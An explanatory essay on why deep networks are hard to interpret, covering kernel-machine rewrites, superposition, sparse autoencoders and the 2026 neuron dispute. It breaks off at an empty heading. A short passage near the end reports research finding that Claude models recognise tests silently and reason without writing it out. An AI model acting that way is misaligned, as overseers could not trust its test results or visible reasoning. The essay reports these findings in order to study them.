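# Why deep networks are hard to interpret, and whether rewriting them as simpler models helps

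## Networks, kernel machines and what it means to understand a model

A deep neural network, or deep network, is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, and one type, the transformer, underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Deep networks predict well, but it is much harder to say what they have learned. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

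One proposal is to rewrite the trained network as a simpler model that makes the same predictions. This is usually a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples. Some theorists hold that this makes a network far easier to interpret, while critics reply that the learned features remain just as obscure. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "interpret".

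### How a deep network computes and learns

A network receives its input as a list of numbers $x$ (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple nonlinear step to every sum, for instance replacing negative results with zero. With two such layers and a single output, the whole calculation is

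$$h_1 = \varphi(W_1 x + c_1), \qquad h_2 = \varphi(W_2 h_1 + c_2), \qquad f(x) = w \cdot h_2 + c,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $w$ and the constants $c$ hold the weights and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear step. The numbers in $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of the network's neurons. Depth would add little without $\varphi$: the matrices would multiply out into one, and the network would be a linear function of its input however many layers it had.

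Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the known answers. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of weights raises it fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \nabla L(w_s),$$

with the learning rate $\epsilon$ setting the size of the step. Take the smallest possible model, $f(x) = wx$, with one weight that starts at zero, and one training example whose input is 2 and whose correct answer is 6. The first prediction is 0, and the gradient of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(6 - 2w)^2$ is −12. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves the weight to 1.2. The next step takes it to 1.92, and it settles at 3, where the prediction is right.

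A deep network does the same with millions or billions of weights at once. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, not to hidden information.

### Designed and learned features

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses in its prediction. For a long time people mostly chose features themselves. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, a credit-scoring company that uses logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on inputs such as the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Someone chose each of these inputs and can explain what it means.

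A deep network usually starts from raw or lightly processed data, and its layers learn their own features during training. Barez and colleagues recount how Zeiler and Fergus, in 2014, visualised what the image classifier AlexNet had learned. Its early layers detected edges, though nobody had programmed them to, and its deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

The survey allows for learned features whose concepts have no natural human description. In its more technical definition, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, that belongs to a concept. The feature's activation must both predict the concept's presence and have a causal effect on it, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes what the model does.

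### A kernel machine, worked by hand

A kernel machine keeps training examples, scores how similar the new input (the query) is to each of them, and adds up the scores:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ is a training example, $K$ is the kernel, and $b$ is a constant. The number $a_i$ sets how strongly and in which direction that example shifts the prediction.

To be a kernel, a similarity score $K$ must be symmetric, so that $K(x, x') = K(x', x)$, and positive semi-definite, which means that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j)$ is never negative, whatever the points $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, explain that the functions meeting these conditions are exactly those that equal a dot product $\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x')$ for some mapping $\Phi$ of the inputs into a "feature space". For example, when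 the inputs are single numbers, the kernel $(1 + xx')^2$ is the dot product of $(1, \sqrt{2}x, x^2)$ with $(1, \sqrt{2}x', x'^2)$. So a kernel machine also has features, the coordinates of $\Phi$, which in the classical version a person fixes in advance by choosing $K$.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x') = e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls.

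In an invented example, a clinic has records of a benign tumour of 1 cm and malignant tumours of 3 cm and 4 cm. A new tumour measures 2.5 cm. We set $\sigma$ to 1 cm and let a positive output mean "malignant". The weights come from the rule that Hofmann and colleagues use as their introductory example, which averages each class in feature space and assigns the query to the class with the nearer average. Written as a kernel machine, the rule gives each malignant example a weight of +½ and the benign example a weight of −1. It sets $b$ to half the difference between the average similarity within the benign class (1, since its only member is identical to itself) and within the malignant class (0.80), or about 0.10.

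| Stored tumour | Distance from query | Kernel value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm, benign | 1.5 cm | 0.32 | −1 | −0.32 |
| 3 cm, malignant | 0.5 cm | 0.88 | +½ | +0.44 |
| 4 cm, malignant | 1.5 cm | 0.32 | +½ | +0.16 |

The contributions and the constant add up to 0.38, so the model classes the tumour as malignant.

People like this because the arithmetic also explains the prediction. A doctor can say that the prediction rests mostly on the tumour's similarity to the 3 cm one, that the benign case counted against it, and that both records are on file. Doctors already argue like this when they cite case studies to support a treatment, as Lipton observes. Many people also seem to want this kind of explanation from a machine. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar et al., 2020), online participants compared methods of explaining networks and preferred explanation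 by example in every domain except classifying sentiment in text.

Much of the ease comes from the example rather than the formula, though. The sum has three terms, the input is one number that everybody understands, and a person picked the similarity measure. A kernel machine built on fifty thousand photographs may keep only the last of these advantages, and one derived from a trained network may have none of them.

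### Three ways in which a network can "be" a simpler model

Exact equivalence is the strongest relation. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, define two models as equivalent if they give the same output for every input. The one-weight model above is equivalent to a kernel machine in this sense. Every step of gradient descent added some multiple of the training input, 2, to the weight, so the final weight of 3 is 1.5 × 2. The function $3x$ is then $1.5 \times (2 \cdot x)$, which is a kernel machine with one stored example, a weight $a_1$ of 1.5 and ordinary multiplication as its kernel. The same reasoning applies to any linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights. Bell and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for classification networks of finite size trained in finite steps, under conditions on the loss and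 on the network's initial output. They use a strict definition of a kernel machine, in which the $a_i$ and $b$ are the same for every query.

Other results hold only in a limit. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, lets the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small and arrives at the kernel-machine form, though with $a_i$ and $b$ that vary with the query. His kernel, the path kernel, compares the model's gradients at two inputs over the whole course of training. A different limit makes the layers infinitely wide. Under the usual scaling of the starting weights, Simon and colleagues explain, training such a network on squared error amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The hidden activations hardly move, so the network learns no features. (Under another scaling, infinitely wide networks do learn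 them.)

How much we can learn about a real network from a limit depends on how close the network is to that limit, which has to be measured. Bell and colleagues found that training with the step sizes people use in practice does not closely follow the path for infinitely small steps. This mismatch introduces significant error into the earlier path-kernel formulas.

A surrogate can be fitted to a network without a theorem linking the two. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compute a kernel from a trained network, fit the weights of a kernel machine on the same training data, and then check how closely the result imitates the network. They call this closeness faithfulness and measure it with a rank correlation, which is high when the surrogate and the network rank the test inputs similarly by confidence in the correct class. Earlier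 work often compared test accuracy, which is a poor substitute because two models can both be 90% accurate and fail on different inputs.

Even an exact equivalence between two models means only that they give the same output for each input. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), this input-output function is enough to describe what a language model does, but interpreting the model requires understanding how it computes that function. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a property of a model's form, rather than of the particular values of its parameters or outputs. On that view, rewriting a network could help because it changes the form while keeping the function. However, the more readable form could differ from the computation the network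 actually performs.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton argues that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, so any claim about it should first define the term. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency from explanations given after the fact.

The strictest kind is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. The tumour example easily meets this standard. Any type of model loses this property if it is large enough, so Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about sets of rules, which can be too long for anyone to work through mentally even if each rule is simple.

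Decomposability requires instead that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with unintelligible inputs is not decomposable. Even when the parts look meaningful, their meaning can change with the choice of inputs. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

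Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the learning procedure. For a linear model, we know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but he saw no such guarantee for deep networks. Later authors use the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to how a model generates its output, and counts nearest-neighbour classification as transparent because the procedure is clear (find the most similar stored case and copy its class). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that the mathematical process from input to output be fully open to scrutiny. A kernel machine meets that standard, but read literally, so does a deep network whose weights are public, so the definition gives no reason to translate one into the other.

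The remaining kind is post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without necessarily showing how the model reached it. Such explanations include text, visualisations and similar examples. Lipton mentions a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because it represents it as similar to certain other tumours. He also describes an older technique that finds these similar cases by comparing hidden activations, without a kernel machine. Because a plausible explanation can mislead, he requires the explainer to state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

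### Which data, and what computation

Someone who asks why a model gave a particular output may want to know which training examples produced it, or what the model computes from the input and how that leads to the answer. Researchers treat these as separate problems. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attributing an output to training data from attributing it to parts of the input or to components of the model. The last two kinds of attribution both concern the model's computation.

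With a kernel machine, we can directly answer the question about data. Engel and colleagues define an example's attribution score as its weight times its similarity to the query, plus an equal share of the constant, so that the scores add up to the output. For the new tumour, the scores are −0.29, +0.47 and +0.20. We can also answer the question about computation here, but only because the kernel compares diameters and we know what a diameter is.

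We can have either of the two answers without the other. The formula $f(x) = 3x$ completely describes the one-weight model's computation but doesn't determine its training history, because an example with input 1 and answer 3 would have led to the same weight. Conversely, suppose the clinic's model took whole scans instead of diameters. Its output could still split into three scores, with the 3 cm tumour's score the highest, but the scores would not show whether two scans had a high kernel similarity because both tumours have ragged edges or because both images carry the same hospital's stamp in the corner. Ordinary kernels in statistics have a version of this problem. In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) name the loss of any interpretation in terms of the original features as a major drawback of the way people now use kernels.

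## Why trained networks are hard to interpret

Companies that build deep networks admit that they do not understand them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls this a fundamental problem for AI safety in its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the company's researchers understand the simple arithmetic each neuron does, but not why all this arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) makes a similar point about activations, which hold rich information about a model's computation but look to people like lists of raw numbers.

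### Many weights, none with a meaning of its own

The most obvious obstacle is size. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights and is small by current standards. Reading them all at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 47 years. But size alone doesn't make something hard to understand. A telephone directory also contains many numbers, and we can use it because each one is next to a name.

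We can't attach names to weights in this way, because what a weight does depends on the other weights. Here is a network with two neurons and two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both neurons give $x_1$ a weight of +1. In a linear model, that would mean that increasing $x_1$ raises the output. Here, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output when $x_2$ is 0 and lowers it when $x_2$ is 1. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to its input's effect, because we could multiply everything inside the first neuron by ten and its output by 0.1 without changing the function.

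With two neurons, we can check all four inputs. In a deep network, a weight multiplies an activation that depends on all the earlier layers, and the effect of the product depends on all the later layers. A hundred neurons, each on or off, allow more than $10^{30}$ combinations. Most of these may never occur, but we can't tell which ones matter by looking at the weights.

### Features that nobody named

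Unreadable weights would matter less if we could read the features they compute, but training doesn't label those features. To label a feature, researchers typically collect the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and guess what those inputs have in common.

A single word may not describe what a neuron responds to. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on recent interpretability research, quotes a description of a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Another neuron fired on "pr", parts of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until a researcher decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there too.

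For many neurons, researchers could find no common theme in the inputs that activate them. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs (recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

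Conversely, a single concept may involve many neurons. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would see it fire for both cats and chairs.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a reason why training might produce such mixtures. A network may need more features than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping directions. They called this superposition. (Domingos uses the word for something different, weights that are a sum of training examples. In this section it always means overlapping features.)

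They studied small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Suppose that there are three features but only two neurons, and that $b$ is zero. Three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. The most even arrangement puts them 120° apart:

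$$u_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, then $h = (1, 0)$. The dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The network replaces the negative values with zero and recovers the input perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers both features at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions sum to zero and the network recovers nothing.

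This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in only 0.7% of inputs. A network that reserved one neuron for each of two features and ignored the third would make an error in 5% of inputs. The two arrangements make errors equally often when each feature is present in half of inputs.

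Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in networks they trained. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important features when every feature was always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

More crowding makes the errors worse. In the pentagon, if two features that are not neighbours occur together, their sum points at the corner between them, which belongs to an absent feature. Before the network adds its constant $b$, the dot product is 0.62 for the absent feature and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, "dog" and "heart" together read as "apple". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says that, because of this interference, toy models tend to give the most common and important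 features dedicated neurons and use more superposition for rarer ones.

In the three-feature network, the first of the two neurons has the value 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others. The second has the values 0, 0.87 and −0.87 for features 1, 2 and 3. Neither neuron corresponds to one feature. We could also rotate all three feature directions by any angle, which would change the neuron values but not how well the network works. This works only because the neurons in $h$ have no nonlinear step of their own. In the layers where real networks do have one, there is more reason to expect individual neurons to line up with features.

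Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. A research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes other possible causes. For example, a network can store two features in two neurons as directions at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

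### Whether there is a correct list of features

If features overlap, researchers need some way to recover the underlying directions. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It expands an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and then reconstructs $h$:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d.$$

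In the basic version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries of $z$, so the autoencoder learns to build each activation from a few columns of $W_d$. Researchers treat each column as a candidate feature and name it by looking at the inputs that make the corresponding entry of $z$ large. In the three-feature example, an autoencoder with three entries should find $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, because almost all non-zero activations lie along those directions.

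This procedure does not give the same list every time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above shared more features than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

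In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the autoencoder instead. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had been incomplete. But bigger autoencoders don't seem to simply get closer to the full list. Many of the larger autoencoder's features split into simpler ones when Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on its columns. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

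The three-feature network shows how the penalty can produce such compounds. Suppose that features 1 and 2 often occur together. With three directions, the autoencoder needs two entries of 1 to reconstruct $u_1 + u_2$, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. But $u_1 + u_2$ is also a vector of length 1. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, it can use that vector with a single entry of 1, which reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. It will then list four features, although the network stores only three.

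So the method can give the wrong list even when a correct one exists, and its instability doesn't prove that real networks have no correct list. But because of that instability, nobody can currently treat an autoencoder's output as the definitive list of a network's features. The names given to features are also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God", which might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God.

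### The 2026 dispute about neurons

A trained model's neurons are fixed, whereas the features an autoencoder finds in the model depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and reported that they are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's, and used them to trace the circuits, or groups of connected components, behind a model's behaviour.

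The argument became much more public in October, with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view but now argues that he and others misread the main evidence for it. The famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's report *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that foxes' faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, and that round shapes have the opposite effect.

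Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then adds related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". If a network is short of neurons, superposition predicts that it should represent unrelated things with the same neuron, while Cammarata's account predicts that its neurons should become less specific, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car. He reports the second result in versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He also improved the model's architecture without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none.

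The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

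Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) gives a better comparison, because both of its figures are for GPT-2 XL. The first is the same 1.7%, and the second is Cammarata's new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 70% depends on this and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

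Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by testing whether the descriptions predict anything. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes each piece of text with only some of its parts, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These results are impressive, but the 95% comes from a comparison with random text. If a neuron's description is "Colorado", it is easy to tell passages about Colorado from random ones, but much harder to predict which passages about Colorado won't make the neuron fire.

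Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an interpreter could ignore most neurons at any given moment. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone trying to follow a larger model's computation therefore has more neurons to examine.

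*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

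Shone and Dunlap agree with the older view on one point, which is that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They consider the fact readable even though it is spread out, because the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. In *Part 2*, they found that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

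Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is not persuaded that this changes much. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. His other objection, as the Hindustan Times describes it, is that even correct labels for individual neurons would not reveal what the neurons do together. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

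I think this objection is only partly right about the neuron work, since tracing circuits is meant to show how neurons combine.

So far, however, the groups that do this have traced particular behaviours, and tracing those can't rule out another that nobody thought to look for.

Two large research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. These decisions are weak evidence about whether neurons are readable, but they suggest that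 neither team expects a full explanation soon.

The new evidence mainly weakens the claim that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Size and composition remain obstacles. The evidence also sets a higher standard for rewriting a network as a simpler model, since the rewritten version must be easier to read than neurons that often already have a usable description.

### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

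In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), the philosopher of science Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network works from not knowing what it has learned from the data. Conventional computer simulations often have only the first problem. Nobody can follow all the steps of a climate simulation, but scientists wrote its equations and know that a certain variable stands for temperature. Deep networks also have the second problem, because their variables come from training rather than from scientists. Boge worries that a network could make a scientific discovery possible while scientists lack the concepts to explain it.

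Size and composition mostly stop us from knowing how a network works, while unnamed features stop us from knowing what it has learned. We can test Domingos's proposal to read a network as a kernel machine separately against each problem.

Boge's two questions are distinct, but in practice we often can't tell what a network has learned without partly understanding how it works. Researchers could say what the "John" neuron had learned only after they examined how the model used its output. In the few cases where researchers have worked out a network almost completely, such as a small one trained on modular addition, they identified the features and the algorithm together.

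The neuron results also suggest that better tools can reduce our ignorance of what a network has learned. They are a limited test of Boge's concern, though, because they come from models of text and photographs, where people already have words for most of what a neuron might detect. A network trained on particle collisions could have equally tidy neurons that correspond to things physicists have no name for.

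### Whether the problem is overstated

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan disputes that opacity is the important problem. She argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so we can't judge whether a technical method makes an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified trust in a prediction or the avoidance of discrimination. If we treat interpretability itself as the goal, we may overlook better ways to get those things.

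This works well when we can measure what we want. To find out whether a lending model treats two groups differently, we can compare its decisions and error rates for both groups and examine its training data. We don't need to know what any neuron means, and a readable model could still discriminate. The clinic in the earlier example could likewise check whether its scan model relies on a hospital's stamp by covering the stamp and running the model again. However, someone has to suspect the stamp first, and looking at the model's features might raise that suspicion.

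Krishnan's argument is weaker when the behaviour we can test may differ from the behaviour we care about. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. If a model can recognise tests, good results on them are less reassuring. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written output may miss more of that reasoning.

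Krishnan's advice to start from the goal is sound even here. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognises a test needs a reliable sign of that, not a full list of the model's features. But for a physicist who wants to know what a network has learned, the goal is to understand the features themselves.

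## The case that a trained network is a readable kernel machine

Domingos argues that a model of any depth trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, as long as its output changes smoothly with its weights. The proof uses little more than the chain rule. Domingos also argues that knowing this makes a deep network much less opaque, and the theorem offers a way to read the network without first identifying its features.

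### From gradient descent to a kernel machine

Gradient descent lowers a loss $L$, which adds up one term for each training example $x_i$. In the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the weights $w$ follow a smooth path:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla_w L.$$

The query $x$ plays no part in training, but its output $f_w(x)$ changes whenever the weights do. The chain rule gives the rate of change:

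$$\frac{d}{dt} f_w(x) = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w L.$$

The weights affect the loss only through the predictions for the training examples. Let $L'_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. Then $\nabla_w L = \sum_i L'_i \nabla_w f_w(x_i)$, and so

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_w(x) = -\sum_i L'_i \, K_t(x, x_i), \qquad K_t(x, x') = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x').$$

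$K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. The gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ lists how much nudging each weight would change the output for $x$. If two inputs have similar gradients, the kernel value is high, and a weight change that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. If the gradients are at right angles, the kernel value is zero, and a small step that corrects the prediction for one input doesn't change the prediction for the other.

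When the loss is half the squared error, $L'_i$ is the prediction for $x_i$ minus its target. At every moment, correcting the error on $x_i$ therefore moves the query's output by an amount proportional to that error and to the kernel value. To get the trained network's output, we add up these movements over the whole of training:

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i \, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt.$$

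Domingos then splits each integral into two factors. One is the path kernel, $K(x, x_i) = \int K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$, which is the total similarity over training. The other is a coefficient $a_i$, which is the average of $-L'_i$ over training, with more weight on the moments when the query and the example were more similar. With $b = f_{\text{initial}}(x)$, the result has the form of a kernel machine:

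$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

### A network with two weights

A very small network shows all these quantities at work. It has two inputs and two weights:

$$f(x) = v_1^2 x_1 + v_2^2 x_2.$$

The squares make the gradient depend on the weights, as it does in a deep network. Both $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$ start at 0.1. The two training examples are A = (1, 0) with target 1 and B = (0, 1) with target 0, and the loss is half the squared error.

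The gradient for an input $x$ is $(2v_1 x_1, 2v_2 x_2)$, so the tangent kernel is $4v_1^2 x_1 x'_1 + 4v_2^2 x_2 x'_2$. Under gradient flow, $v_1^2$ grows at the rate $4v_1^2(1 - v_1^2)$, while $v_2^2$ shrinks at the rate $4(v_2^2)^2$. If we stop when $v_1^2$ reaches 0.9, training ends at time 1.10 with $v_2^2$ at 0.069.

For the query (1, 1), the trained network gives 0.9 + 0.069 = 0.969. Domingos's formula divides this output as follows.

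| Source | Path kernel | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | – | 0.200 |
| Example A | 2.197 | 0.364 | +0.800 |
| Example B | 0.364 | −0.084 | −0.031 |

(The number 0.364 appears twice by coincidence.) The prediction for A was too low throughout training, and correcting it raised the output for the query. The prediction for B was slightly too high, and correcting it lowered the output a little.

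The similarity scores changed during training. At the start, the query had a tangent kernel value of 0.4 with both examples. By the end, the value was 3.6 with A and 0.28 with B, making the query about thirteen times as similar to A as to B by this measure. We can interpret this change easily because the model has only two inputs and we can see that training made the first one count for more.

### What Domingos concludes

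His most direct claim concerns the weights. If we add up all the changes that gradient flow makes to them, we get

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{initial}} - \sum_i \int L'_i \, \nabla_w f_w(x_i)\, dt.$$

The trained weights are their starting values plus a sum of the training examples, each represented by its gradients. Domingos calls this sum a superposition of the examples, using the word in his own sense. In the two-weight network, example A raised $v_1$ from 0.316 to 0.949, and example B lowered $v_2$ from 0.316 to 0.264. We can therefore trace every change in a weight to the training examples that caused it, even when the weight means nothing on its own.

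Domingos also claims to have found the right space for comparing examples. People often try to explain a prediction by looking for training examples close to the query in Euclidean distance or another simple measure, without knowing whether the network uses anything similar. The path kernel comes from the network itself and has an exact relation to its output. Inputs that are far apart can be close in this space. For example, he points out that the peaks of a sine wave are all close in gradient space, however far apart they are.

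The kernel also reflects the designers' knowledge. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, and Domingos notes that this makes the kernel translation invariant. The clinic in the earlier example had to choose a similarity measure for its tumours. If it trained a network on scans instead, it wouldn't have to choose one, and the theorem would still split each prediction into signed contributions from every training scan.

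Domingos adds that a network makes this comparison with almost no extra computation, because it has already combined the training examples in its weights and matches the query to all of them at once. An ordinary kernel machine has to store its examples and match the query to each one. The network's approach makes prediction faster but doesn't help explain the result. Finding out what each example contributed requires separating the examples again, using the training data and a record of the path the weights took during training.

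He also questions whether deep learning discovers new representations at all, since the gradients come from a function that people defined in advance. The answer depends on how much the kernel changes during training, and it doesn't affect the claim about readability.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

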